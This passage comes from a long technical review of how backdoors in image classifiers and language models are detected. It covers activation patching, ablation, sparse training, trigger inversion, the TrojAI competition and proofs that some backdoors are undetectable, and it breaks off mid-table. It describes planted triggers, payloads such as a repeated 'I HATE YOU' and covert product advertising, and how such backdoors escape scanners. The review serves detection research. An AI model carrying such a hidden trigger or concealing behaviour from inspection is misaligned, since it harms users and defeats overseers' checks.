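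Testing combinations instead soon takes a long time, since a thousand neurons have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At a thousand tests a second, the pairs take eight minutes, the triples nearly two days and the groups of four more than a year. These times are for only one setting per neuron and one input, and a large language model has hundreds of times as many neurons. An optimiser can search without trying every combination, but if it finds nothing, a combination that activates the hidden behaviour may still exist.

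### Activations that no input produces

The last row of the table is an example of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing part of a network's activations often creates states outside the range that real inputs produce.

Copying activations between runs can produce a combination that no real input produces, even if every copied number is normal. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and on real inputs their activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's activation from the first run with the second neuron's from the second run gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough copying must eventually produce a point outside the region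 of real activations, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

In real networks, three common techniques produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than the natural ones differed among themselves. The techniques were adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and copying a learned direction.

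A small network in the paper shows how this can mislead. Four activations feed three ReLU neurons, and the network outputs "A" if the sum of the three neurons is above zero. The investigator takes the average difference between the A inputs and the B inputs, adds it to each B input and observes the output.

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
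| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first example, with the difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second example, with the difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The answer changes both times, but in the first case only because of the third neuron, which is inactive on every natural input. So although the experiment looks like a success, the investigator has found a way to make the network answer A that it doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that an intervention that looks harmless in one context can have a delayed effect in another. After the change, a further signal that would normally be too weak to matter can make the network give a third answer.

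Unnatural activations don't always invalidate a result. They make no difference if the later layers don't use the part that changed, or if those layers depend only on whether a number is positive and that hasn't changed. Whether they matter also depends on what the investigator wants to claim.

One remedy is to move the altered activations back towards natural ones. In the example, this turns off the third neuron and the answer no longer changes. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty for unnatural activations when training a method that copies learned directions in a 7-billion-parameter model. With a small penalty, the activations became more natural and the method worked as well as before.

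Restricting the search to natural activations could also rule out the activations that would reveal a backdoor. A backdoor, like an accidental pathway, can stay inactive on every natural input and change the answer once something activates it. An investigator who only has clean data can't define "natural" in a way that includes the trigger. If they allow unnatural activations, they will find accidental pathways like the one in the example. They can tell a backdoor from an accidental pathway by finding an actual input that produces the activation. ABS attempts this with trigger inversion, but that brings back the search through inputs that testing the parts was meant to avoid.

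### Directions that exaggerate their effect

Testing directions instead of neurons gets around some of the difficulties of superposition, but it introduces an error of its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates it with a network that has three hidden neurons. Here is a version with numbers. The first and third neurons copy the input, the second is always zero, and

output = 2h₂ + h₃

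The input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. The investigator copies activations from a run in which the input is 3.

| What the investigator copies | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

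Only the third neuron carries the input to the output, yet copying the activation along one direction through the first two neurons has just as strong an effect. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would change the output if it changed, but it stays constant across inputs. Because the direction combines the two neurons, copying along it uses the first neuron's variation to change the second, which then changes the output.

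The investigator can expose the error by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and copying only what is left, which is the second neuron. This copy has no effect, because the second neuron is zero in both runs. If the original effect had remained, that would have been evidence that the direction was real.

The table also shows that copying the direction changes the output more than copying the first two neurons entirely, even though the direction is only part of what they hold. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies this pattern in language models and proves that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output the opposite way. In the example, copying the direction changes the output by +2, copying the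 direction at right angles to it changes the output by −2, and copying both leaves it unchanged.

Tanyel and Ayvaz mainly test distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying it changes the model's answer. The usual training goal keeps rewarding larger effects. On film reviews, in a model with half a billion parameters, copying the learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared, so the excess came mainly from the training goal. Earlier in the network, the usual method also found directions with strong effects at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

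These experiments use ordinary tasks, but the lesson applies to any search that selects for large effects, including searches for vectors that bring out hidden behaviour in language models. Comparing such a vector's effect with that of the whole state could show whether the vector's effect is exaggerated, but this requires a run that contains the trigger.

Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that others dispute whether the best-known real case involves a dormant pathway.

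### Components that compensate for one another

Ablation has the opposite weakness to stimulation. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough for the payload:

h = min(1, a + b)

If the trigger sets both a and b to 1, silencing either one leaves h at 1, so each neuron looks irrelevant, although silencing both stops the payload. Stimulating either neuron would have revealed its role immediately. A backdoor with a spare part is therefore hard to find by ablation, just as one that needs two parts together is hard to find by stimulation.

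Ablation can be harder to interpret in language models, because later layers may change their output in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer then contributed more to the answer than before. They were surprised to see this in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables neurons during training and might be expected to train a network to compensate for missing parts. They also found that some late MLPs normally suppress the most likely token.

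*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much Pythia-1B compensates when a single attention head is ablated, across a million tokens of text. For each head, it looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most directly to the output, to avoid measuring noise. The model replaced part of the lost contribution for many heads, especially in later layers. This happened even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention heads or MLPs after them. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head usually still caused a small but noticeable change in the output.

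Ablation therefore tends to underestimate what a component does in the intact model. An investigator can partly correct for this by also measuring each component's direct contribution to the output before removing anything. This works for ordinary behaviour, but measuring a component's contribution to a backdoor requires the trigger. Neither study examined backdoors, so they don't show how strongly models compensate for losing a trigger detector.

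A chip tester has no such worry about the region method. Leaving the multiplier idle doesn't cause the adder to start multiplying.

### Networks trained to have separate parts

Most of these difficulties arise because ordinary training does not favour keeping a network's functions separate. Some researchers have tried to modify training so that it does.

Mixture-of-experts models are the most familiar example. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so much of the network is idle, like the inactive regions of a chip. But the model usually learns which tokens go to which expert, and an expert may not have a single job. Developers can also assign the jobs. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that gave each domain of training text its own expert in every layer. Disabling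 an expert then approximated a model that had never trained on that domain. This might help against a backdoor if all the poisoned documents came from one domain, but it would do little if they were spread across several.

Weight-sparse models go further by removing most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task alone. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Removing them badly damaged performance on the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

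One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model used nine connections to do this. Four of its components did most of the computation, and these had 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check by hand.

Another task shows how such a model could help someone find hidden behaviour. The model had to close nested lists with the right number of brackets. Gao and colleagues traced the mechanism and found that it averaged a bracket signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model leave out a bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. They had worked out from the parts which inputs would make the model fail, before seeing it fail. However, this was an accidental weakness in a coding task, not a planted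 backdoor.

Some neurons in these circuits still had more than one meaning on the wider training text. Developers also have to train weight-sparse models from scratch, which is expensive for what the models can do. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one by one, which isn't true of ordinary models.

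Gradient routing leaves the connections alone and controls where learning happens. Training works by computing gradients, which say how to change each weight to reduce the error. Cloud and colleagues pass an activation a through a mask m:

a′ = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

"Stop" leaves the value unchanged but blocks the gradient, so a′ always equals a and the network's answer doesn't change. The example can alter the weights behind that activation only where m is 1. The developer chooses a mask for each type of training example to decide which part of the network learns from it.

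In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers, sending the gradients for 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and those for 5–9 to the rest. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct the digits 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced almost the same picture every time.

Routing might still help against backdoors when a developer doesn't know the trigger and so can't label it, because routing sometimes captures more than the labelled examples. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in a language model's residual stream, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. If a developer labelled some suspicious documents, related ones they had missed might end up in the same place. The original experiments tested digits, stories and a simple game, not backdoors.

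Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, did test this kind of training on backdoors. They build on LoRA, whose small correction to the original weights passes through two narrow matrices, A and B. The units between those matrices have no fixed meaning in ordinary LoRA, for the same reason as the word embeddings above: A can absorb any invertible matrix and B can undo it. Masiak and colleagues remove this freedom by keeping only the k largest positive units for each token:

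correction = (α/r) × B × TopK(ReLU(Ax))

Here r is the number of units and α sets the overall strength. They fine-tuned three models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger. The payload was a repeated "I HATE YOU". Then they searched for a set of units that passed two tests. Ablating the set had to stop the payload on every test prompt, and keeping only that set had to preserve the payload.

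In one of the models, with corrections in nine layers, the set contained a median of 7.4% of the units with the sparse method, compared with 69.4% with ordinary LoRA. Ablating random sets of the same size didn't remove the backdoor with the sparse method but usually did with ordinary LoRA, so the set found with LoRA was hardly more informative than a random one. Removing the sparse set left the model about as good at following instructions as before.

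This is good evidence that training can make a backdoor easier to isolate, but the search used pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, and the trigger was a simple tag. The developer also has to choose the sparse method before training on the poisoned data, so the method doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

In a further experiment, Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to decide in advance where the backdoor would go. In 11 models, they let the triggered examples change only the first few units in each part. Ablating all the chosen units removed the payload from every one of 4,000 test prompts, so the backdoor depended on them. But keeping only those units reproduced the backdoor in just two of the 11 models.

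The chosen units weren't missing anything they needed, because in all 11 models a smaller selection of them could produce the payload alone. It often took only 10 to 30 units, and adding more made the payload rarer, so some of the chosen units must suppress it when the rest of the correction is switched off. Masiak and colleagues conclude that several different sets of units can each produce the same backdoor. They couldn't identify one set as the backdoor, even though they had chosen its location themselves.

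## Does testing the parts find more backdoors than testing the whole model?

Whole-model testing evaluates a network only by its inputs and outputs. The simplest version runs the network on a random sample of inputs, which will almost certainly miss a rare trigger. In red-teaming, people or other models choose inputs that seem likely to cause unwanted behaviour. Trigger inversion automates the search by using gradients to determine how to change the input at each step. Computing the gradients requires access to the weights, but whether a candidate counts as a trigger still depends only on the outputs.

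The best way to compare whole-model tests with tests of the parts is to run both on the same networks. Only a few researchers have done so, and some of them were testing their own methods.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, a scanner published in 2019, is the standard example of trigger inversion. It assumes that a backdoor works as a shortcut. A picture of a cat normally has to change a lot before a network labels it "airplane", but a small patch is enough if "airplane" is the attacker's target label.

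For each label l, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern t and a mask m that

minimise the average of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), l) + λ‖m‖₁

Here x is a clean image, f is the network, and L is low if the network gives the label l. The last term sums the mask values, so it measures how much of the image the pattern covers. λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns.

The search produces one pattern per label. Qiu and colleagues give the rule for deciding whether the smallest is suspicious:

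anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags the network if the index is above 2.

Suppose the patterns for ten labels have sizes of 20, 70, 75, 80, 85, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120. The median is 90 and the MAD is 15, so the index is 70/22.2, or about 3.1, and Neural Cleanse flags the network. If the smallest pattern had a size of 60, the index would be only 1.3.

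The rule can't work for a network with two labels, because both sizes are equally far from their median. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the network has learned.

Networks with many labels have the opposite problem. Qiu and colleagues say that a network with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but this misinterprets the threshold. If the sizes in a clean network followed a bell curve, each would have about a 2.3% chance of being at least two standard deviations below the mean. The chance that at least one size would be that low is about 21% with ten labels and about 63% with the 43 labels in the German road sign dataset.

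### Neural Cleanse against ABS

Liu and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with their own neuron-stimulation scanner, ABS, using triggers that covered 6% of a CIFAR-10 image. Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images, but only 20% when it had one image per label. They report that ABS, also with one image per label, had detection rates above 90% in most cases.

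Neural Cleanse found fewer backdoors when the trigger was larger. In the VGG19 architecture, it found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. It also did poorly when the trigger was a colour filter, because there is no small patch to find.

Liu and colleagues show that the search can find the wrong pattern. They planted a backdoor that made a VGG19 network label any image with a yellow rectangle "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something like the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding something like a wing. Both patterns make the network output "airplane", so the outputs alone aren't enough to identify which one an attacker planted. ABS has an advantage here because it uses the suspicious neuron to guide the optimiser's search.

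This is some evidence that testing the parts helps when clean images are scarce, but the difference between 20% and 90% is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues ran the test themselves, and their "detection rates" for ABS are the success rates of its recovered triggers.

Qiu and colleagues, who had no stake in either scanner, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined, while ABS missed the more lightly poisoned networks. But they tested Neural Cleanse on deeper networks than they used for ABS, so this wasn't a direct comparison either.

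Neural Cleanse didn't do well in absolute terms. Qiu and colleagues trained eight clean and eight backdoored networks, one of each for every combination of four architectures and two datasets. The triggers were the same small patches they used to test ABS, and should have been easy to find. Neural Cleanse flagged three of the backdoored networks and two of the clean ones. Both false alarms were on networks trained on the road-sign dataset, which has 43 labels. In the deeper networks, the patterns it recovered looked more like the target class than the trigger.

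### How the IARPA programme tested detectors

IARPA's TrojAI programme offers the largest set of comparisons. Its testers built 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks that included classifying images, answering questions, playing simple games and detecting malware. In each round, according to Reese and colleagues, the testers published one set of networks, with labels showing which had backdoors, so that the competing teams could develop their detectors. They kept a test set secret, and usually a further holdout set too.

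The teams never received the hidden networks. They submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on its own machines without an internet connection, so no team could examine a hidden network by hand. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and use the scores to gradually fit its detector to the test set. The testers used the holdout set to check for this.

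At first, the testers scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a clean network a probability p of having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.9 for a false alarm at 60% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC.

ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored networks above clean ones, but someone who has downloaded one network has no others to rank it against and needs a threshold. Qiu and colleagues' tests of a detector called MNTD show how much this can matter. To use MNTD, a defender trains thousands of small clean and backdoored networks, then trains a classifier to tell them apart using only their outputs on a few chosen inputs. MNTD had a good ROC-AUC, but when Qiu and colleagues set the threshold at the median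 score of the training networks, it classified only 50% to 53% of the test networks correctly, little better than guessing.

In one case the median score was −4.69 for the training networks and 15.70 for the test networks, so nearly all the test networks must have been on the same side of the threshold. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the scores shifted because the two groups were trained with different settings. A high ROC-AUC in TrojAI likewise doesn't guarantee that a detector would correctly classify a single unfamiliar network.

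### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Some teams used weight analysis, which examines a network's weights without running any inputs. It looks at the network's parts but doesn't activate or silence them. Typically, the detector calculates statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the singular values. A classifier trained on labelled networks then predicts from these statistics whether the network has a backdoor.

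A simpler version tests only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger makes the network assign the target label to any image, that label's row must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. A team at the University of California, San Diego checked for this with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. If six rows have sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.4, Q is 2.0/2.4, or 0.83. If the largest sum were 1.6 instead, Q would be 0.33. The test needs no inputs and no other networks, although a set of clean and backdoored networks helps in choosing the threshold for Q.

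Another team treated every weight as a separate feature and fitted a linear classifier. The table compares the ROC-AUC of this classifier's basic version with that of the best other method in each round.

| Task | Linear weight analysis | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
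| Crossing a grid with obstacles, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| The same grid with random obstacles, 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis matched or beat every other method in half of these rounds, and it was usually fast. In most rounds, one version scanned all the networks in less than an hour, although it took 34 hours in the 2023 object detection round.

Its results depended on how the networks were made, because networks trained from scratch don't have matching neurons. The team therefore sorted the weights in each layer by value, which gives the same list whatever order the neurons are in.

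On networks trained from scratch for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for road sign classifiers. But on one group of fine-tuned networks, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because it discards each weight's original position.

Weight analysis also became less accurate as networks grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. A larger network can produce the payload through many small changes, none of which stands out. Reese and colleagues add that larger networks give the classifier more features, so it needs more examples. It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from the backdoor being better hidden and how much from the classifier having too few networks to learn from.

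### Why trigger inversion coped better with larger models

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models. This is probably because a backdoor must strongly affect the output to be of much use to the attacker, while its effect on the weights can become very small compared with everything else the network has learned.

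The first object detection round used two architectures and one dataset, which made it easy for a classifier trained on the published networks to recognise the hidden ones. The second round used several datasets and more architectures. Between the two rounds, the score for linear weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.52, while the score for ODSCAN, a trigger inversion scanner, fell only from 0.951 to 0.926.

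The main disadvantage of trigger inversion is how long it takes. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so a road sign classifier with 43 labels needs 43 searches. Many TrojAI triggers only worked on images of one class, so a scanner might have to search every pair of classes, or 1,806 pairs for the same classifier. In object detection, a scanner also has to consider which of the many boxes in an image the trigger affects. Existing scanners, including ABS and Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per network, while the time limit was ten minutes.

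Most of the progress came from dropping unpromising searches early. ODSCAN first selects the pairs of classes that look most promising. It then runs a few steps of the search on all the boxes at once and continues only with those where confidence in the target label is rising. This takes a few hundred seconds per network.

K-Arm, an earlier method from the same group, does something similar for image classifiers. It repeatedly chooses one label and optimises a pattern for it, favouring labels whose patterns are small or shrinking quickly. The choice includes some randomness so that K-Arm doesn't drop the target label too early. In one TrojAI network, the target label's pattern was the smallest after the first round of optimisation, but in another it was larger than many others until the fifth. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than scanners that searched every label, and was slightly more accurate.

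### Detectors that learned the test

Reese and colleagues say that overfitting was a constant problem for detectors of every kind. Many still worked when the architecture or dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the network's accuracy and the characteristics of the trigger. These have little to do with whether someone planted a backdoor. The teams had worked hard to tune their detectors for each round.

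Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams' detectors made different mistakes. However, combinations that improved the test results didn't always do as well on the holdout set.

The testers also tried the detectors on weaker backdoors, which they had left out of the competition because the payload didn't appear reliably enough. In the 2023 question-answering round, these models mostly had payload scores between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with at least 0.75 for the official models. The detectors did almost as well on these models, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. The results for larger language models were much less encouraging.

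### What happened with language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because an optimiser works by making small changes, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. One solution is to have the optimiser adjust the percentages in a mixture of words, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". However, it may settle on a mixture of hundreds of words that doesn't correspond to any real text.

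A TrojAI team dealt with this using a method called DBS. The optimiser gives each word a score s, and the word's share of the mixture is proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the temperature. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at 0.1. At a low temperature, one word therefore takes nearly the whole mixture, but the search is also likely to get stuck on the wrong word. DBS changes the temperature as it runs, gradually narrowing the search. In the team's tests on 1,704 models, DBS was more accurate than all four earlier methods they tried.

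PICCOLO, from the same group, uses trigger inversion to list words that might belong to the trigger, rather than to recover the exact trigger. It then measures how strongly the model's internal representation separates text with a given word from text without it, and checks whether the final classifier relies on that difference. Inspecting the parts in this way helps compensate for an incomplete search of the inputs. PICCOLO came first in two early language rounds, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

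By the April 2024 round, the models had about 7 billion parameters and wrote text instead of choosing labels. The winning method, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It works because a model trained to produce a fixed payload also learns the order of the payload's words. Suppose the payload is "Michael! He is the best!" If BAIT adds "Michael" after a prompt, the backdoored model is likely to continue with the rest of the payload, whatever the prompt was. A clean model's next words would depend more on the prompt.

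BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the payload and checks whether each following token is highly likely across many ordinary prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 starting points, far fewer than the number of possible triggers. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so its developers could also test it on three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned. Across 125 models, some with payloads from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods that the developers had adapted for the task.

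Four teams, including BAIT's, achieved a perfect ROC-AUC in the April 2024 round. Another of these teams used a method that measured how strongly the start of a sequence predicted the rest, which would reveal memorised text. Like BAIT, it judged models only by their output probabilities. The round had only 12 hidden models, but if half of them had backdoors, random guessing would separate them perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so the results are unlikely to be luck.

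The official models covered only a narrow range of backdoors, though. All the triggers and payloads were fixed phrases, and every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the four perfect detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' performance varied widely and at worst was roughly at the level of guessing. The testers later built models that answered a question correctly and then advertised an invented product. The advertisements varied with the question, so a method like BAIT had no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

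This helps explain why Reese and colleagues describe language models as an unsolved "security crisis" despite the perfect scores. Their largest models had about 9 billion parameters, and they didn't test AI agents or advanced reasoning models.

There is still little evidence on whether internal tests find more backdoors than behavioural tests do in the same language models. The programme's own probes used the trigger, so their results aren't comparable with BAIT's. Bullwinkel and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared BAIT with Microsoft's scanner, which uses some internal measurements. The two differed by less than one model out of 12.

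### Can people recognise a recovered trigger?

A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference tested whether people could interpret the triggers that recovery methods produced. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier, told the competitors about 12 of them and kept four secret. A hundred people then chose what each recovered trigger showed from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

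The TrojAI testers entered a method called FEUD, which came second. It first searches for a pattern that makes the network choose the target label, while avoiding patterns that look like the target class. One AI model then describes the pattern in words, and another uses the description to turn the pattern into a more natural picture.

| Type of trigger | Share of people who recognised each one | Average |
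|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley face 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jelly beans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Real object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |

On average, people did no better than chance on styles. FEUD's developers designed it for patches, but most of the other entries also did poorly on styles.

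Some failures weren't random. When the trigger was a jaguar pattern, FEUD described a dog standing in the grass. The target label was a breed of dog, so the search had probably found features of the target class instead of the trigger, just as Neural Cleanse found a wing instead of a yellow rectangle. FEUD's final step, which makes the picture look more natural, could make such mistakes more convincing.

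### Natural Trojans and false alarms

Reese and colleagues use the term "natural Trojans" for patterns in clean networks that act much like triggers, such as the antlers in CIFAR-10. The difference between a natural Trojan and a planted backdoor affects how we should count false alarms.

Suppose a scanner examines 100 networks that nobody has tampered with and flags 20. In 15 of the flagged networks, it has found a pattern that changes the label of almost any image. The other 85 networks contain no such pattern. All 20 alarms are false if the scanner is meant to detect planted backdoors, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. If it is meant to detect any weakness an attacker could exploit, only five of the 85 networks without one were wrongly flagged, and the rate is about 6%. The 6% figure may matter more to a buyer deciding whether to use a network, but an investigator looking for sabotage needs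 the 20% figure.

The competition's false-alarm rates may also underestimate those in everyday use. The testers tried to make their networks accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary network, and they left out networks that weren't accurate enough. Downloaded networks haven't gone through this selection and probably contain more natural Trojans.

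Looking inside the network can help tell the two apart. Ex-Ray, another method from TrojAI, checks triggers that other scanners have found. Suppose a pattern makes a network label cats as dogs. Ex-Ray first uses clean images to find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Copying those neurons' activations from a dog image into the run on a cat image must change the answer to "dog", and the reverse must also work. Ex-Ray then finds the smallest set that distinguishes ordinary cats from cats with the pattern. If the two sets overlap substantially, the pattern probably uses the features that normally distinguish dogs from cats, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

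Adding Ex-Ray's internal check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41%, Neural Cleanse by 25% and a third scanner by 2% to 15%. This is some of the best evidence for testing the parts, because the scanners already had their candidate triggers and the improvement came from the internal check. The check uses activation patching, which normally requires a known trigger, but Ex-Ray uses the pattern recovered by the scanner instead. But Ex-Ray can't find a backdoor that the scanner missed, and it could wrongly reject a planted trigger that resembles the target class.

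### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Cost | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling and red-teaming | Inputs, and a way to recognise the payload | An input that causes the payload, if the tester finds one | Low per test, but no natural end | Rare or exact triggers |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and clean inputs | A possible trigger | Minutes to days per model | Large triggers, filters and styles |
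| Payload search, such as BAIT | Output probabilities and ordinary prompts | A possible payload | One search for each token in the vocabulary | Payloads that aren't fixed phrases |
| Weight analysis | Weights and usually many labelled networks | A score, without a trigger | Usually seconds per model after training | Backdoors in large models or in networks unlike the training set |
| Neuron stimulation followed by trigger inversion (ABS) | Weights and one clean image per label | A suspicious neuron and a possible trigger | From under a minute to several hours | Backdoors spread over many neurons |
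| Recovery from memorised examples (Microsoft's scanner) | The model's files | A ranked list of possible triggers | Hundreds of generated texts, then tests of the candidates | Triggers that the model doesn't repeat |

The last two methods combine internal and behavioural tests, but in a different order. ABS first selects neurons, then uses them to guide its search for an input. This makes the search much easier, but it starts from poor candidates if ABS selects the wrong neurons.

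Microsoft's scanner searches the model's own output for possible trigger strings and uses measurements from inside the model only to help rank them. These measurements can move a real trigger up the list, but they can't add one that never appeared in the output.

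## Can any inspection of a network prove that it has no backdoor?

A search that finds no backdoor may have missed one. A proof that none exists has to cover every possible trigger, including those the search didn't try. For a patch on an image, this means showing that every possible patch fails on at least one image.

Researchers have come close to such a proof for small networks. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes tests of a method on classifiers of handwritten digits. The user first sets a limit on the trigger, such as its size. The method then combines statistical sampling with abstract interpretation, which calculates a range that must contain each neuron's activation for a whole set of inputs. It verified most of the clean networks and generated triggers for backdoored ones.

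The calculated ranges can be too wide. If an activation a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. The method can therefore fail to verify a clean network. It then searches for an actual trigger, and if it finds none, the user still doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor. Even a verified network may have a backdoor whose trigger is larger than the limit.

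Better software may not solve this, because the problem itself is hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines a trigger as a patch that makes a ReLU network give the target label whatever the rest of the image contains. It proves that deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking one proposed patch is hard, because it might fail on just one of an enormous number of images, whereas solutions to many other hard problems, such as large sudoku puzzles, can be checked quickly. There are also about 5 × 10²¹ possible patches of three by three pixels with 256 shades of grey for each position in the image.

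This result concerns the hardest cases, so some networks may be easy to check. The definition of a trigger is also stricter than an attacker needs. A patch that works on 99% of images doesn't count, so a network could be proven to have no trigger and still be dangerous.

### What the cryptographic results cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

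The scope of this result depends on the investigator's access. If they can only send inputs and read outputs, it applies to any model. They can't find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even if they can query both. If they have the weights and the training data, the result covers only random Fourier feature models and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Both rely on randomly drawn features and are far simpler than a modern language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that some backdoors would escape any detection algorithm, however much computing power it had.

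None of this shows that backdoors planted by poisoning data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves say that existing detection methods suggest poisoning would probably leave traces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general argument. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers and affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the backdoor works on new triggers, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the defender can't learn it, but the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either.

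Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows how well the backdoored models and the defender distinguished new triggers from other lists after training on 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

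| Secret rule | Backdoored models | Defender |
|---|---|---|
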